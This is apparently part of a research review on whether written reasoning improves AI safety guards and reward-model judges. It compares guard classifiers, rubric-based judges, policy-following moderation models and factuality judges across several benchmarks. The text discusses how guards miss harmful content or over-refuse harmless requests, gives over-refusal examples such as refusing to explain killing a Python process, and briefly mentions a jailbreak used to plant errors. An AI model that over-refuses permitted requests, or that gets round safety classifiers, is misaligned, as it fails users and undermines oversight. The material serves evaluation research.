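*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) splits a safety judgment into three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer complies or refuses, and whether the answer itself is harmful. When one answer in a pair refuses and the other complies, the label for the request is usually enough to determine which is better. The refusal is better if the request is harmful, and the helpful answer is better if it is harmless.

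Suppose a user who claims to be a chemistry teacher asks how to make a nerve agent at home. Answer A refuses in one sentence, and answer B describes a procedure. A reward model can easily choose A without reasoning first, so reasoning would help little and could lead to the wrong choice. In a long chain of thought, the model might mark A down for being brief or give weight to the user's claim to be a teacher.

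Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process that has stopped responding. Answer A refuses to discuss violence, and answer B gives the command. A judge that reacts to the word "kill" picks A. If it first writes out what the request means, it can identify the process as a running program and pick B. But reasoning could also lead the judge to treat the harmless request as harmful, for example if its reasoning turns to whose computer the process is running on.

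Other verdicts depend on a rule that a judge can't work out by reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants a policy on posts about cheating in the game. Another forum might welcome the same posts, so a judge has to know the forum's policy.

### Thinking against a written rubric

Jayarao and colleagues found in tests on RewardBench that thinking helped less with judging safety than several low-compute additions to the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three Qwen3 models. The last column gives the 4B model's compute relative to the plain prompt.

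| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Compute, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no thinking | 47.8 | 71.6 | 84.2 | 1.0 |
| Thinking | 48.1 | 71.7 | 87.7 | 1.5 |
| Reference answer, no thinking | 49.7 | 67.9 | 90.0 | 1.2 |
| Three labelled examples, no thinking | 55.7 | 78.4 | 90.6 | 3.6 |
| Seven labelled examples, no thinking | 58.0 | 79.8 | 91.7 | 7.6 |
| Rubric, no thinking | 44.0 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 1.3 |

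Thinking made almost no difference to the two smaller models. It corrected 6.2% of the 4B model's verdicts and made 2.7% wrong that had been right, a gain of 3.5 points. Choosing the better mode for each pair would have given 90.4% accuracy, 5 points below the rubric without thinking. Thinking helped slightly more in the multilingual test, where the 4B model's safety accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.0%. Zhang and colleagues also found that thinking helped little on safety and sometimes hurt.

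The rubric lowered the accuracy of the smallest model (0.6B) by 3.8 points, although Jayarao and colleagues write that rubrics achieve higher accuracy across model scales. Part of that drop may come from formatting, since the share of outputs without a verdict in the required format rose from 2.8% to 5.8% with the rubric. The model was also less accurate than guessing when given the plain prompt, so it may have been too weak to use the criteria at all.

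### What the rubrics gave away

Jayarao and colleagues argue that the result arises because safety evaluation follows a policy, and a judge needs the specific criteria of that policy more than it needs open-ended reasoning. Their rubrics describe a good refusal as clear, brief and polite, and penalise answers that repeat slurs or leak usable details.

More valuably, the rubrics also establish whether a request is harmful before the judge begins. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of the five subsets in RewardBench's safety category. Four of the rubrics state that the correct behaviour is to refuse. The fifth covers harmless prompts from XSTest, a set designed to expose excessive caution, and states that the judge should look for a direct answer. In the Python example, a judge with the fifth rubric would only have to notice which answer refuses.

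A judge in ordinary use has no such help, so 95.3% overstates what a general safety policy would achieve. A fairer test would give the judge one policy for all five subsets, without indicating which subset a request came from, and compare its accuracy with and without thinking. Jayarao and colleagues did not test thinking together with a rubric, so their results don't show whether combining them would add their gains together. Thinking could have added at most 4.7 points to the 4B model's 95.3%.

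The labelled examples are better evidence for their explanation. An example shows which answer counts as better without stating whether the next request deserves a refusal, and both three and seven examples led to higher accuracy than thinking at every model size. Reference answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped the 4B model more than thinking did, perhaps because a reference that refuses is a strong hint, but they lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy.

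### False alarms and missed harm

An average over the five subsets can hide gains on some and losses on others. A judge that always preferred the refusal would do very well on four of them and fail on the harmless XSTest prompts. If thinking made a judge more likely to prefer compliant answers, its accuracy would rise on those prompts and fall on the other subsets. Jayarao and colleagues give only one safety score for each method, so their results can't show whether this happened.

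Research on guards, which are classifiers that screen requests or answers for harmful content, does separate the two kinds of error. Unlike a reward model, a guard labels one text at a time, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A reward model has to mark down a needless refusal, which a guard that checks answers for harm will pass because it contains nothing harmful. A reward model must also rank two answers that both refuse, even though a guard would give them the same label. Findings about guards therefore apply most directly to the part of a reward model's task that concerns whether the request is harmful.

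*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, with and without reasoning first. It reports accuracy and recall at a strict threshold, meaning the share of harmful texts a model catches when it may flag at most 1% of harmless ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, without → with reasoning |
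|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained as a guard | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by 2.3 points. A count of that model's changed verdicts, apparently from before its training as a guard, helps explain the drop. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others, so false alarms fell to 453. Chegini and colleagues present this count as an illustration of how reasoning raises accuracy, even though this model's accuracy fell. If both figures cover the same texts, reasoning made the model more lenient, and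 the number of harmful texts it missed must have risen by more than the 642 false alarms it avoided. A reward model that changed in this way would do better on harmless requests that sound dangerous and worse on dangerous ones.

The balance between the two errors also varies greatly by dataset. With reasoning, the model trained as a guard caught 97.4% of the harmful answers in the XSTest data but flagged 17.9% of the harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, another safety dataset, it caught only 55.0% of the harmful answers and flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. The same model was too strict for XSTest's labels and too lenient for WildGuardTest's, which suggests that the two datasets were labeled by different standards of harm.

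### Why reasoning hurts at a strict threshold

The losses in recall occur because reasoning leads the guard to give some harmless texts very high scores. Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 harmless texts and may flag at most 10. If it scores 30 of them above 0.99 after reasoning, the threshold must be higher than at least 20 of those scores. The guard then misses every harmful text that scores below the threshold, even one with a score of 0.98. Chegini and colleagues found that scores without reasoning were more moderate, so harmless texts received the highest scores less often.

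In one of their examples, a model's probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. They report the same upward trend on average across many false alarms. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose texts that the model ended up flagging. Even if reasoning moved the scores up and down at random, texts with high final scores would show a rise on average. The comparison of recall with and without reasoning doesn't have this problem.

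Pairwise judging doesn't require one threshold for all requests, so this loss won't necessarily lower a reward model's pairwise accuracy. The loss matters when a developer uses the judge to block answers.

Chegini and colleagues also tried instructing models to label a text unsafe only if they were at least a stated percentage certain. With reasoning on and the threshold at 90%, recall on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Without reasoning, this kind of instruction had smaller effects or none. This suggests that reasoning may help a model use a written rule, although the experiment didn't test a full safety policy.

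### Guards trained with and without reasoning

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 127,000 training examples with 460,000 steps of written reasoning. They trained Llama-based guards to imitate the reasoning, then used DPO on hard examples. Over 13 benchmarks, the 8B guard's average F1 was 20.8% above that of LLaMA Guard 3, a guard of the same size that gives its verdict without reasoning first, and 5.7% above that of GPT-4o with a chain of thought. These results favor reasoning guards, but GuardReasoner and LLaMA Guard 3 learned from different data, so reasoning is only one possible cause of the gap between them.

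Na removed that difference by training guards on GuardReasoner's examples, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. The scores below are F1 averaged across harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, and across three training runs.

| Base model | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | – | 82.90 |

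On Llama, reasoning made no measurable difference. On T5 it made results worse, though Na treats that result as secondary because T5 may have had trouble generating long text. ModernBERT works like a scalar scorer, so it has no version with reasoning. It scored higher than the released 1B and 3B versions of GuardReasoner (82.05 and 82.50) and used about a hundredth of the computation of the 1B version. Na doesn't claim that the architecture is better, because ModernBERT's pretraining is also newer.

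These results seem to conflict with those of Chegini and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B on the same examples and found that reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The results probably differ because the baselines do. Chegini and colleagues apparently trained one model on the written reasoning and then switched reasoning off, whereas Na trained a separate model to give immediate verdicts. Training on the written reasoning had lowered the accuracy of the Chegini model's immediate verdicts by 3.1 points. Na's comparison is more relevant to a developer choosing what to build, although it covers only small models trained by imitation.

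Na also argues that the guard settles on its verdict before it writes the reasoning. When the guard wrote several chains of thought for the same text, the majority verdict changed on only 5.1% of inputs. This doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, because sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. Na's more direct evidence comes from a simple classifier that read the guard's internal state. It put the average probability of harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and just before the verdict. But the average could stay the same even if individual verdicts changed in both directions.

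A guard may still benefit from extra computation that it doesn't write out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which learned from a guard that writes out its reasoning but uses internal representations instead of text. LR-Guard had a higher F1 than its teacher in two of three tests that resembled its training data and in four of six that didn't. The written text was evidently not essential, but these results don't show that a guard can do without intermediate steps.

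*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) presents similar evidence that models answering users may deliberate far less when making safety decisions than their long reasoning suggests. Deciding whether to refuse differs from judging someone else's refusal, but both depend on recognising a harmful request.

### Reasoning from a policy in the prompt

In all these experiments with trained guards, the model has to infer the rule from labelled examples. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, a developer instead supplies the rule as a written policy, along with the content to judge, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a label. The two versions, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, are fine-tuned from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which also reason.

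OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with the original gpt-oss models and with Safety Reasoner, a similar internal tool, on three tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once, and its output counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels for all of them. The other two are public datasets scored by F1.

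| Model | All policies correct (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. A model that got each of seven policies right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

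Reasoning and access to the policies were not enough for high accuracy. The original gpt-oss models also reason and presumably received the same policies, but they scored 11.5 and 13.8 points below the versions that OpenAI had trained to apply policies. The larger original model, about six times the size of the smaller one, scored only 0.4 points higher. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts, so expert labels matter even for a judge that works from a written policy. OpenAI did not test the models without reasoning or without a policy, so it did not measure the separate effect of each.

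Knowing the policy may help a model judge content, based on a comparison between GuardReasoner's 1B model and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On ToxicChat, which supplied some of GuardReasoner's training examples, the 1B model's F1 was 73.9, 6 points below gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, which supplied none, its F1 was 69.8, 13 points below. OpenAI tested its own models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on the moderation set with its internal policies. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ greatly in size and the researchers used different scoring procedures.

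### Policy, labels and deliberation

The evidence suggests that a judge's accuracy here depends mainly on whether it knows the policy, which it can learn from training labels or be given in writing. Reasoning before judging mostly helps the judge apply a policy it already has.

When a safety policy is stable, training a classifier on labels appears to work at least as well as reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard. The labels don't need to be perfect. When Na corrupted 30% of ModernBERT's training labels, its F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6, and with a quarter of the training data it still reached 81.4. The high safety scores of scalar reward models on RM-Bench fit this pattern, since these models also learn the rule from labels.

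A written policy is more useful when the rule is new or changes often, because a developer can edit the text without collecting labels and retraining. OpenAI combines the two methods in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small classifiers find the relevant content and Safety Reasoner then checks it against the detailed policy.

Na expects reasoning to help with policies that have several steps or interacting rules, unlike the short labelling tasks in the usual benchmarks. For instance, a policy might allow general information about a drug but forbid giving dosages, except to a verified clinician. A judge would have to work out who is asking, what the answer reveals and which rule takes priority, and writing out intermediate steps could help.

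## Judging factual accuracy

A developer can put a whole safety policy in the prompt, but not every fact that an answer might get wrong, so a judge of factual accuracy mostly has to rely on what it learned in training. Written reasoning may help the judge recall a fact, but can't supply one it never learned.

### What a chain of thought can add

Let D be everything the judge starts with: the question, the answers and the weights of its network. The judge generates its chain of thought C from D and from the random numbers used in sampling. Those numbers have no connection with the world, so for any fact F,

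P(F | D, C) = P(F | D).

The chain of thought adds no evidence about F beyond what D already contains. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. An ideal judge that could use everything in D would therefore be equally accurate with or without a chain of thought.

Reasoning can help a judge use facts it has already learned, because a single pass through the network uses only part of what the weights store. Suppose a user asks which opened first, the Brooklyn Bridge or the Eiffel Tower. Answer A names the tower and answer B names the bridge. The judge may have learned both opening dates but not which came first. Once it writes down 1883 for the bridge and 1889 for the tower, it can easily compare them and choose B.

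By writing out its reasoning, a judge can also find contradictions in an answer. If an answer describes a chemist who was born in 1912 and won a prize in 1930 at the age of 25, at least one of those details must be wrong, and the judge can work this out without knowing anything about the chemist. With a long answer, the judge can list the claims and check each one separately, which makes it less likely to miss one false date among nine true ones.

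Suppose a user asks when the library in a small village opened, and answer A gives 1931 while answer B gives 1934. If the judge's weights contain neither the date nor any information that bears on it, reasoning won't make its choice more accurate than a guess. The judge might write that many village libraries opened in the 1930s, which fits both answers. It might also make up the date 1934, state it as fluently as a date it had learned, and choose B for that reason.

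The possible gain therefore depends on how many facts the judge has stored but can't use immediately. If a judge can settle 50% of pairs at once and another 10% only after writing down what it knows, and guesses on the remaining 40%, its accuracy is 75% without reasoning (50 + 50/2) and 80% with it (60 + 40/2). Longer reasoning can't reduce the 40%. In mathematics, by contrast, the question usually contains nearly everything a judge needs to find the answer, so reasoning can settle many more pairs.

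### Scores on RewardBench 2's factuality questions

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Malik and colleagues generated some answers by giving models only the prompt, and others by also telling them to include subtle errors. The table compares results in factuality and mathematics as percentages. Guessing would give 25%.

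| Reward model | Type | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | Language-model judge | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar scorer | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language-model judge | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar scorer | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language-model judge | 67.4 | 85.2 |

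Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length, beat the best scalar scorer by 12 points in mathematics but trailed it by 9 points in factuality. Like other leaderboards, this one doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a model can be excellent at judging mathematics and mediocre at judging facts.

A scalar scorer with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to know more about the world than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so something else probably explains its lead. Deliberate errors may leave traces in the wording that a scorer can learn to recognise. Another possible explanation is that the labels come from two language models, so a judge would lose points when it correctly disagreed with both.

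The scorer may also have learned information in training that a prompted judge lacks. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 looked up factual claims, and the scorer's weights can store some of what they found, either as facts or as signs that a claim is doubtful.

Larger scalar scorers did better on factuality. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 76.2% with 3 billion parameters and 84.6% with 8 billion. Malik and colleagues' own Llama scorers reached 74.3% with 8 billion parameters and 81.3% with 70 billion. Larger models may do better because they store more facts, but the larger scorers also did about 8 points better in mathematics, so knowledge may not be the only reason.

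Liu and colleagues planted errors in RM-Bench's chat pairs with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Human annotators checked both answers in all 183 pairs, so these pairs isolate the planted errors more cleanly.

In Wu and colleagues' same-weights comparison, reasoning raised accuracy by only about a point on pairs in which a model had deliberately falsified a fact. A model usually has to know a fact to falsify it on purpose, so many judges probably know it too. These pairs should therefore suit a judge that uses reasoning to recall facts. Since the gain was small, it seems that a judge can often use a fact it knows without writing it down.

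### Recall and calculation in JudgeBench's knowledge questions

The college-level questions in JudgeBench's knowledge category cover many subjects, and such questions can require calculation as well as recall. For example, a physics question might ask for the final temperature when 2 kg of water at 20°C mixes with 1 kg at 80°C. A judge that knows the principle can calculate (2 × 20 + 1 × 80) / 3 = 40°C and reject any other answer. By contrast, identifying which court case established a legal doctrine involves no calculation.

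Reasoning could therefore help with some judgments of factual accuracy and have no effect on others, or make them worse. Research on problem solving suggests that this difference matters. Sprague and colleagues found that most of the gain from reasoning on MMLU's exam questions came from items with an equals sign.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* lists results for several kinds of judge. The table shows their percentage accuracy on knowledge and on JudgeBench's reasoning puzzles.

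| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar scorer | 59.7 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning, prompted | 59.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, rewarded for verdicts | Reasoning, trained | 55.8 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | Reasoning, trained | 66.9 | 86.7 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning, trained | 79.9 | 70.4 |
| GRAM-R² | Reasoning, trained | 90.9 | 83.7 |

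DeepSeek-R1 beat the older Skywork scorer by 16 points on the puzzles but did no better in knowledge. That comparison understates how well R1 judges knowledge pairs, because Tan and colleagues count a generative judge's verdict as right only if it picks the correct answer in both orders of presentation. If each model guessed whenever it couldn't tell which answer was correct, and R1 guessed afresh in each order, R1 would have judged about 45% of the knowledge pairs without guessing and the scorer only 19%. But the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers reach 70% and 77% accuracy in knowledge, so a scalar scorer can also judge far more than 19% of the pairs without guessing.

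The reasoning judges in the table score from 56% to 91% on knowledge, so what they learned in training must matter a lot. GRAM-R² learned from more than a million preference and reasoning examples, some from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* credits these data for GRAM-R²'s strength in knowledge. This agrees with the information argument, since training, unlike reasoning, can add facts to the weights.

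Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning show little benefit from reasoning when judging factual accuracy. Both of Wu and colleagues' models were less accurate in the knowledge category when they reasoned, though the larger drop was about nine of the 154 pairs, so part of it could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also found small gains or losses. Higher reasoning effort helped o3-mini a little, perhaps because it improved recall or because some questions need calculation.

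The quality of the reasoning also matters, as the two Qwen3 14B judges show. They differ only in their reward, which for the second judge also depended on how well its reasons matched those of human annotators. The second judge got 17 more knowledge pairs right, and a 30B judge got 12 more right with the same change in reward.

Those extra verdicts probably came from better use of facts already stored in the weights, although fewer contradictions between the two orders may also have helped. An analysis of the judges' written reasons supports the first explanation. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of reasons in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. When training also rewarded good reasons, that share was 0.05%. A judge that only praises the answer it prefers isn't checking the other answer's claims, even if its reasoning is long.

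### Judges that read the answerer's reasoning

A judge can also read reasoning that another model wrote. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models answer questions with a chain of thought, then showed a judge either the short answer alone or the answer with the chain. The judge had to give its verdict immediately in both conditions, so the experiment tests how well judges assess another model's reasoning, not whether judges should reason themselves.

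One question was when Toyota first came to the United States. The answering model's reasoning mentioned both 1957 and 1958, gave no evidence favoring either, and ended with 1958. The answer labeled correct was 1957. The question is also ambiguous, because Toyota founded its American sales company in 1957 and began selling cars there in 1958. For a judge model that lacks this information, the reasoning provides nothing beyond the answering model's choice of year.

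Showing the judge the chains hurt its accuracy most clearly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Qwen3-32B answered 35.6% of the sampled questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the labels 35.6% of the time. Without the chains, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of these answers and agreed with the labels 54.6% of the time. With the chains, it accepted 93.6% and its agreement fell to 41.2%.

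Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all items. The table converts some of their results on Natural Questions into the percentage of right answers and the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its chain.

| Judge | Answers written by | Agreement with labels | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
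|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 54.6 → 41.2 | 76 → 99 | 57 → 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 63.4 → 76.2 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 75.8 → 84.0 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.0 → 51.6 | 94 → 97 | 17 → 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.0 → 55.8 | 92 → 78 | 12 → 63 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use a chain as evidence. The second and third rows are weaker support for this than they seem, because only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the labels 76.8% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse than that even with the chains. Claude did better, but mostly by rejecting more answers, including many right ones. Its balanced accuracy, which weighs right and wrong answers equally, fell from 81% to 74%.

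The wording of the prompt may have encouraged this. Tu and colleagues prompted the judge to output "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and they counted "uncertain" as a rejection. A judge that became less sure after reading a hesitant chain would therefore appear to have found the answer wrong.

The last two rows of the table are more troubling. Without the chain, GPT-4o rejected 83% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, so it usually had enough knowledge to doubt them. With the chain, it accepted 87% of them despite having that knowledge. Tu and colleagues suspect this happens because DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong.

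### Inserted statements and the contrast with mathematics

To find out what judges respond to in a chain, Tu and colleagues took chains that Qwen3-8B had written for Natural Questions and added four statements unrelated to the question at the beginning or end. One statement was that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made one or more of the four false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They did not change the answers, 44.8% of which were right.

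The table gives the share of answers that each judge accepted when the statements came at the beginning, in per cent.

| Judge | Answer alone | Original chain | Four true statements | One false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

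Four true statements made DeepSeek-V3.1 reject 99% of the answers, including nearly all the right ones. An ideal judge would have ignored the statements, since they were irrelevant to the answers. False statements usually lowered acceptance further, though acceptance didn't fall steadily as their number increased. Statements had less effect at the end of the chain, where true ones reduced Qwen3-8B's acceptance only from 91.0% to 86.0%.

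Tu and colleagues interpret the drop after true statements as an effect of fluency: judges are more likely to accept an answer when its chain reads smoothly. This would explain why Qwen3-8B accepted so many wrong answers when shown the original chains. Llama 3.1 8B, however, accepted nearly every answer when shown any chain at all.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, showing the judge, Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised its agreement with the labels from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it could have improved this much without checking anything, because 94% of the answers were right and it now accepted 99% of them.

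A balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems removes that advantage. On this set, the chains lowered agreement from 67.9% to 57.9% for Qwen3-8B, from 80.0% to 56.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 95.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o. Only one of the six judges, Llama 3.1 8B, improved. A persuasive chain can therefore mislead a judge in mathematics as well as on facts.

The remedy may differ between the two subjects, however. A judge allowed to reason could redo the calculation in a mathematical chain and find the false step, but with the Toyota chain it could only try to recall the facts again. Tu and colleagues did not let their judges reason before the verdict, so they did not test whether reasoning would have protected the judges in either subject.

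One experiment came close to testing the effect of a model's own reasoning. Three Qwen3 models answered factual questions and then judged their own answers in the same output. Compared with when they judged the short answer separately, their agreement with the labels barely changed for the 8B model (63.4% to 63.2%), fell for the 14B model (64.6% to 59.8%) and rose for the 32B model (55.4% to 60.1%). The average change is close to zero, which is expected if the reasoning contained little that the models couldn't already use. But the models wrote this reasoning to answer the questions, and reasoning written to check an answer might help more.

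### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested judges that did reason first. They used 160 business and finance questions written by financial professionals, each with a reference answer, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges, each writing a chain of thought and taking the majority verdict from five attempts.

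One question is about a two-year telephone lease that begins on 1 April. The customer pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to show the effect on the accounts at 31 December. The accounting rule for low-value assets spreads the $21,000 total evenly, at $10,500 a year. Nine months of that is $7,875, so the customer must record $4,875 on top of the $3,000 already paid. A judge can derive these figures if it has learned the rule, but if it treats the payment as the expense, it will get $3,000 and reject the right answer, even with perfect arithmetic.

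Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a κ of 0.86 would mean agreeing on 93% of items, and a κ of 0.16 would mean agreeing on 58%.

When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts (κ) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer. Without a reference, judges also agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Reasoning five times did not make up for the missing knowledge. This is consistent with the information argument, since every attempt uses the same weights.

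When the prompt included a reference answer written by an expert, judges recovered much of the lost agreement on questions they couldn't answer, so they had mainly lacked the right answer. This helps to rule out the possibility that those questions were harder to judge for other reasons. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could even judge better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o could without one. Krumdick and colleagues did not test a judge that gave only a verdict, so their results don't show how much the reasoning contributed on questions that the judges could answer.

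A reference answer or a web search can give a judge the information it lacks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy rose from 64.5% with no added information to 85.2% with the relevant knowledge and 91.9% with the reference answer.

The reference has to be correct, though. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues measured an overall κ of 0.69 with the experts' references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references they had deliberately made wrong. They also found accidental mistakes in the references that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark, where 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

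## Transfer to unfamiliar domains

No preference dataset covers everything that users ask about. A reward model trained on general chat may be used to judge answers about contract law, so its accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs also matters. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that generative reward models usually generalise better outside their training data than scalar scorers do. But the matched comparisons they cite come from reasoning tasks such as school mathematics, where written reasoning often helps on familiar questions too. The advantage may also have causes other than reasoning.

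### Why the two kinds might transfer differently

The last layer of a scalar scorer is trained from scratch on only the preference pairs. If most of the better answers in those pairs use bullet points, rewarding bullet points may reduce the loss almost as much as checking the content would. This shortcut works on test pairs from the same source but fails in a domain where good answers are written in plain paragraphs.

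A language model writes a text verdict using the same output layer it used in pretraining. Mahan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 60.6% on RewardBench with immediate verdicts, before any training as a judge. A scorer with an untrained last layer would perform at chance. Training a model to give text verdicts can adjust an ability it already has, which may leave less room for shortcuts.

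Reasoning could help by giving the judge a procedure that works for any subject. A judge that has learned to list a question's requirements and check each answer against them can do this for questions about leases as well as Python scripts, provided it has learned enough law to make the checks.

The loss function is a less likely cause. Let Z_A and Z_B be the logits, the raw numbers that a verdict-only judge turns into probabilities for the letters A and B. If A is the better answer and only these two letters count, the loss is

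−log( exp(Z_A) / (exp(Z_A) + exp(Z_B)) ) = −log σ(Z_A − Z_B),

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of scores. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, use this identity to connect the two kinds of model. What differs is how each model arrives at the two numbers. The verdict-only judge uses its pretrained output layer, and it reads both answers together with an instruction in words.

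### Reasoning and voting in the first matched comparison

Mahan and colleagues also used RewardBench to test the models from their UltraFeedback comparison, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For judges trained in several rounds, the figures are from the last round.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, immediate verdict | 52.3 | 60.6 |
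| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Trained, verdict-only | about 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Trained with DPO, one chain of thought | 72.1 | 79.2 |
| Trained with DPO, vote over 32 chains | 73.6 | 82.6 |

(The paper also gives 77.8% for the untrained judge with reasoning on RewardBench, and 81.9% for the DPO judge with voting, apparently from an earlier round.)

The scalar scorer matched the trained judges on UltraFeedback but fell behind the verdict-only judge on RewardBench. The verdict-only judge doesn't reason before judging, so part of the better transfer appeared without reasoning. It also beat PairRM, a scorer that reads both answers together, which suggests that reading the answers side by side doesn't fully explain the better transfer.

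With a single chain of thought, the DPO judge scored between 78.3% and 79.2% on RewardBench over the three rounds, about the same as the verdict-only judge. Nearly all of its lead over that judge came from voting, which added 3.0 to 3.5 points.

Voting does depend on reasoning, however. A verdict-only judge assigns each letter a fixed probability, so a vote over many samples only recovers the more probable letter. A reasoning judge can produce a different chain of reasoning each time. If 70% of its chains reach the right verdict on a pair, a majority vote over three independent chains is right 78% of the time, but if only 40% do, the vote is right 35% of the time. Voting therefore helps on pairs where most chains reach the right verdict and hurts on the others. The gain on RewardBench comes from reasoning many times, which takes 32 times as much compute as reasoning once.

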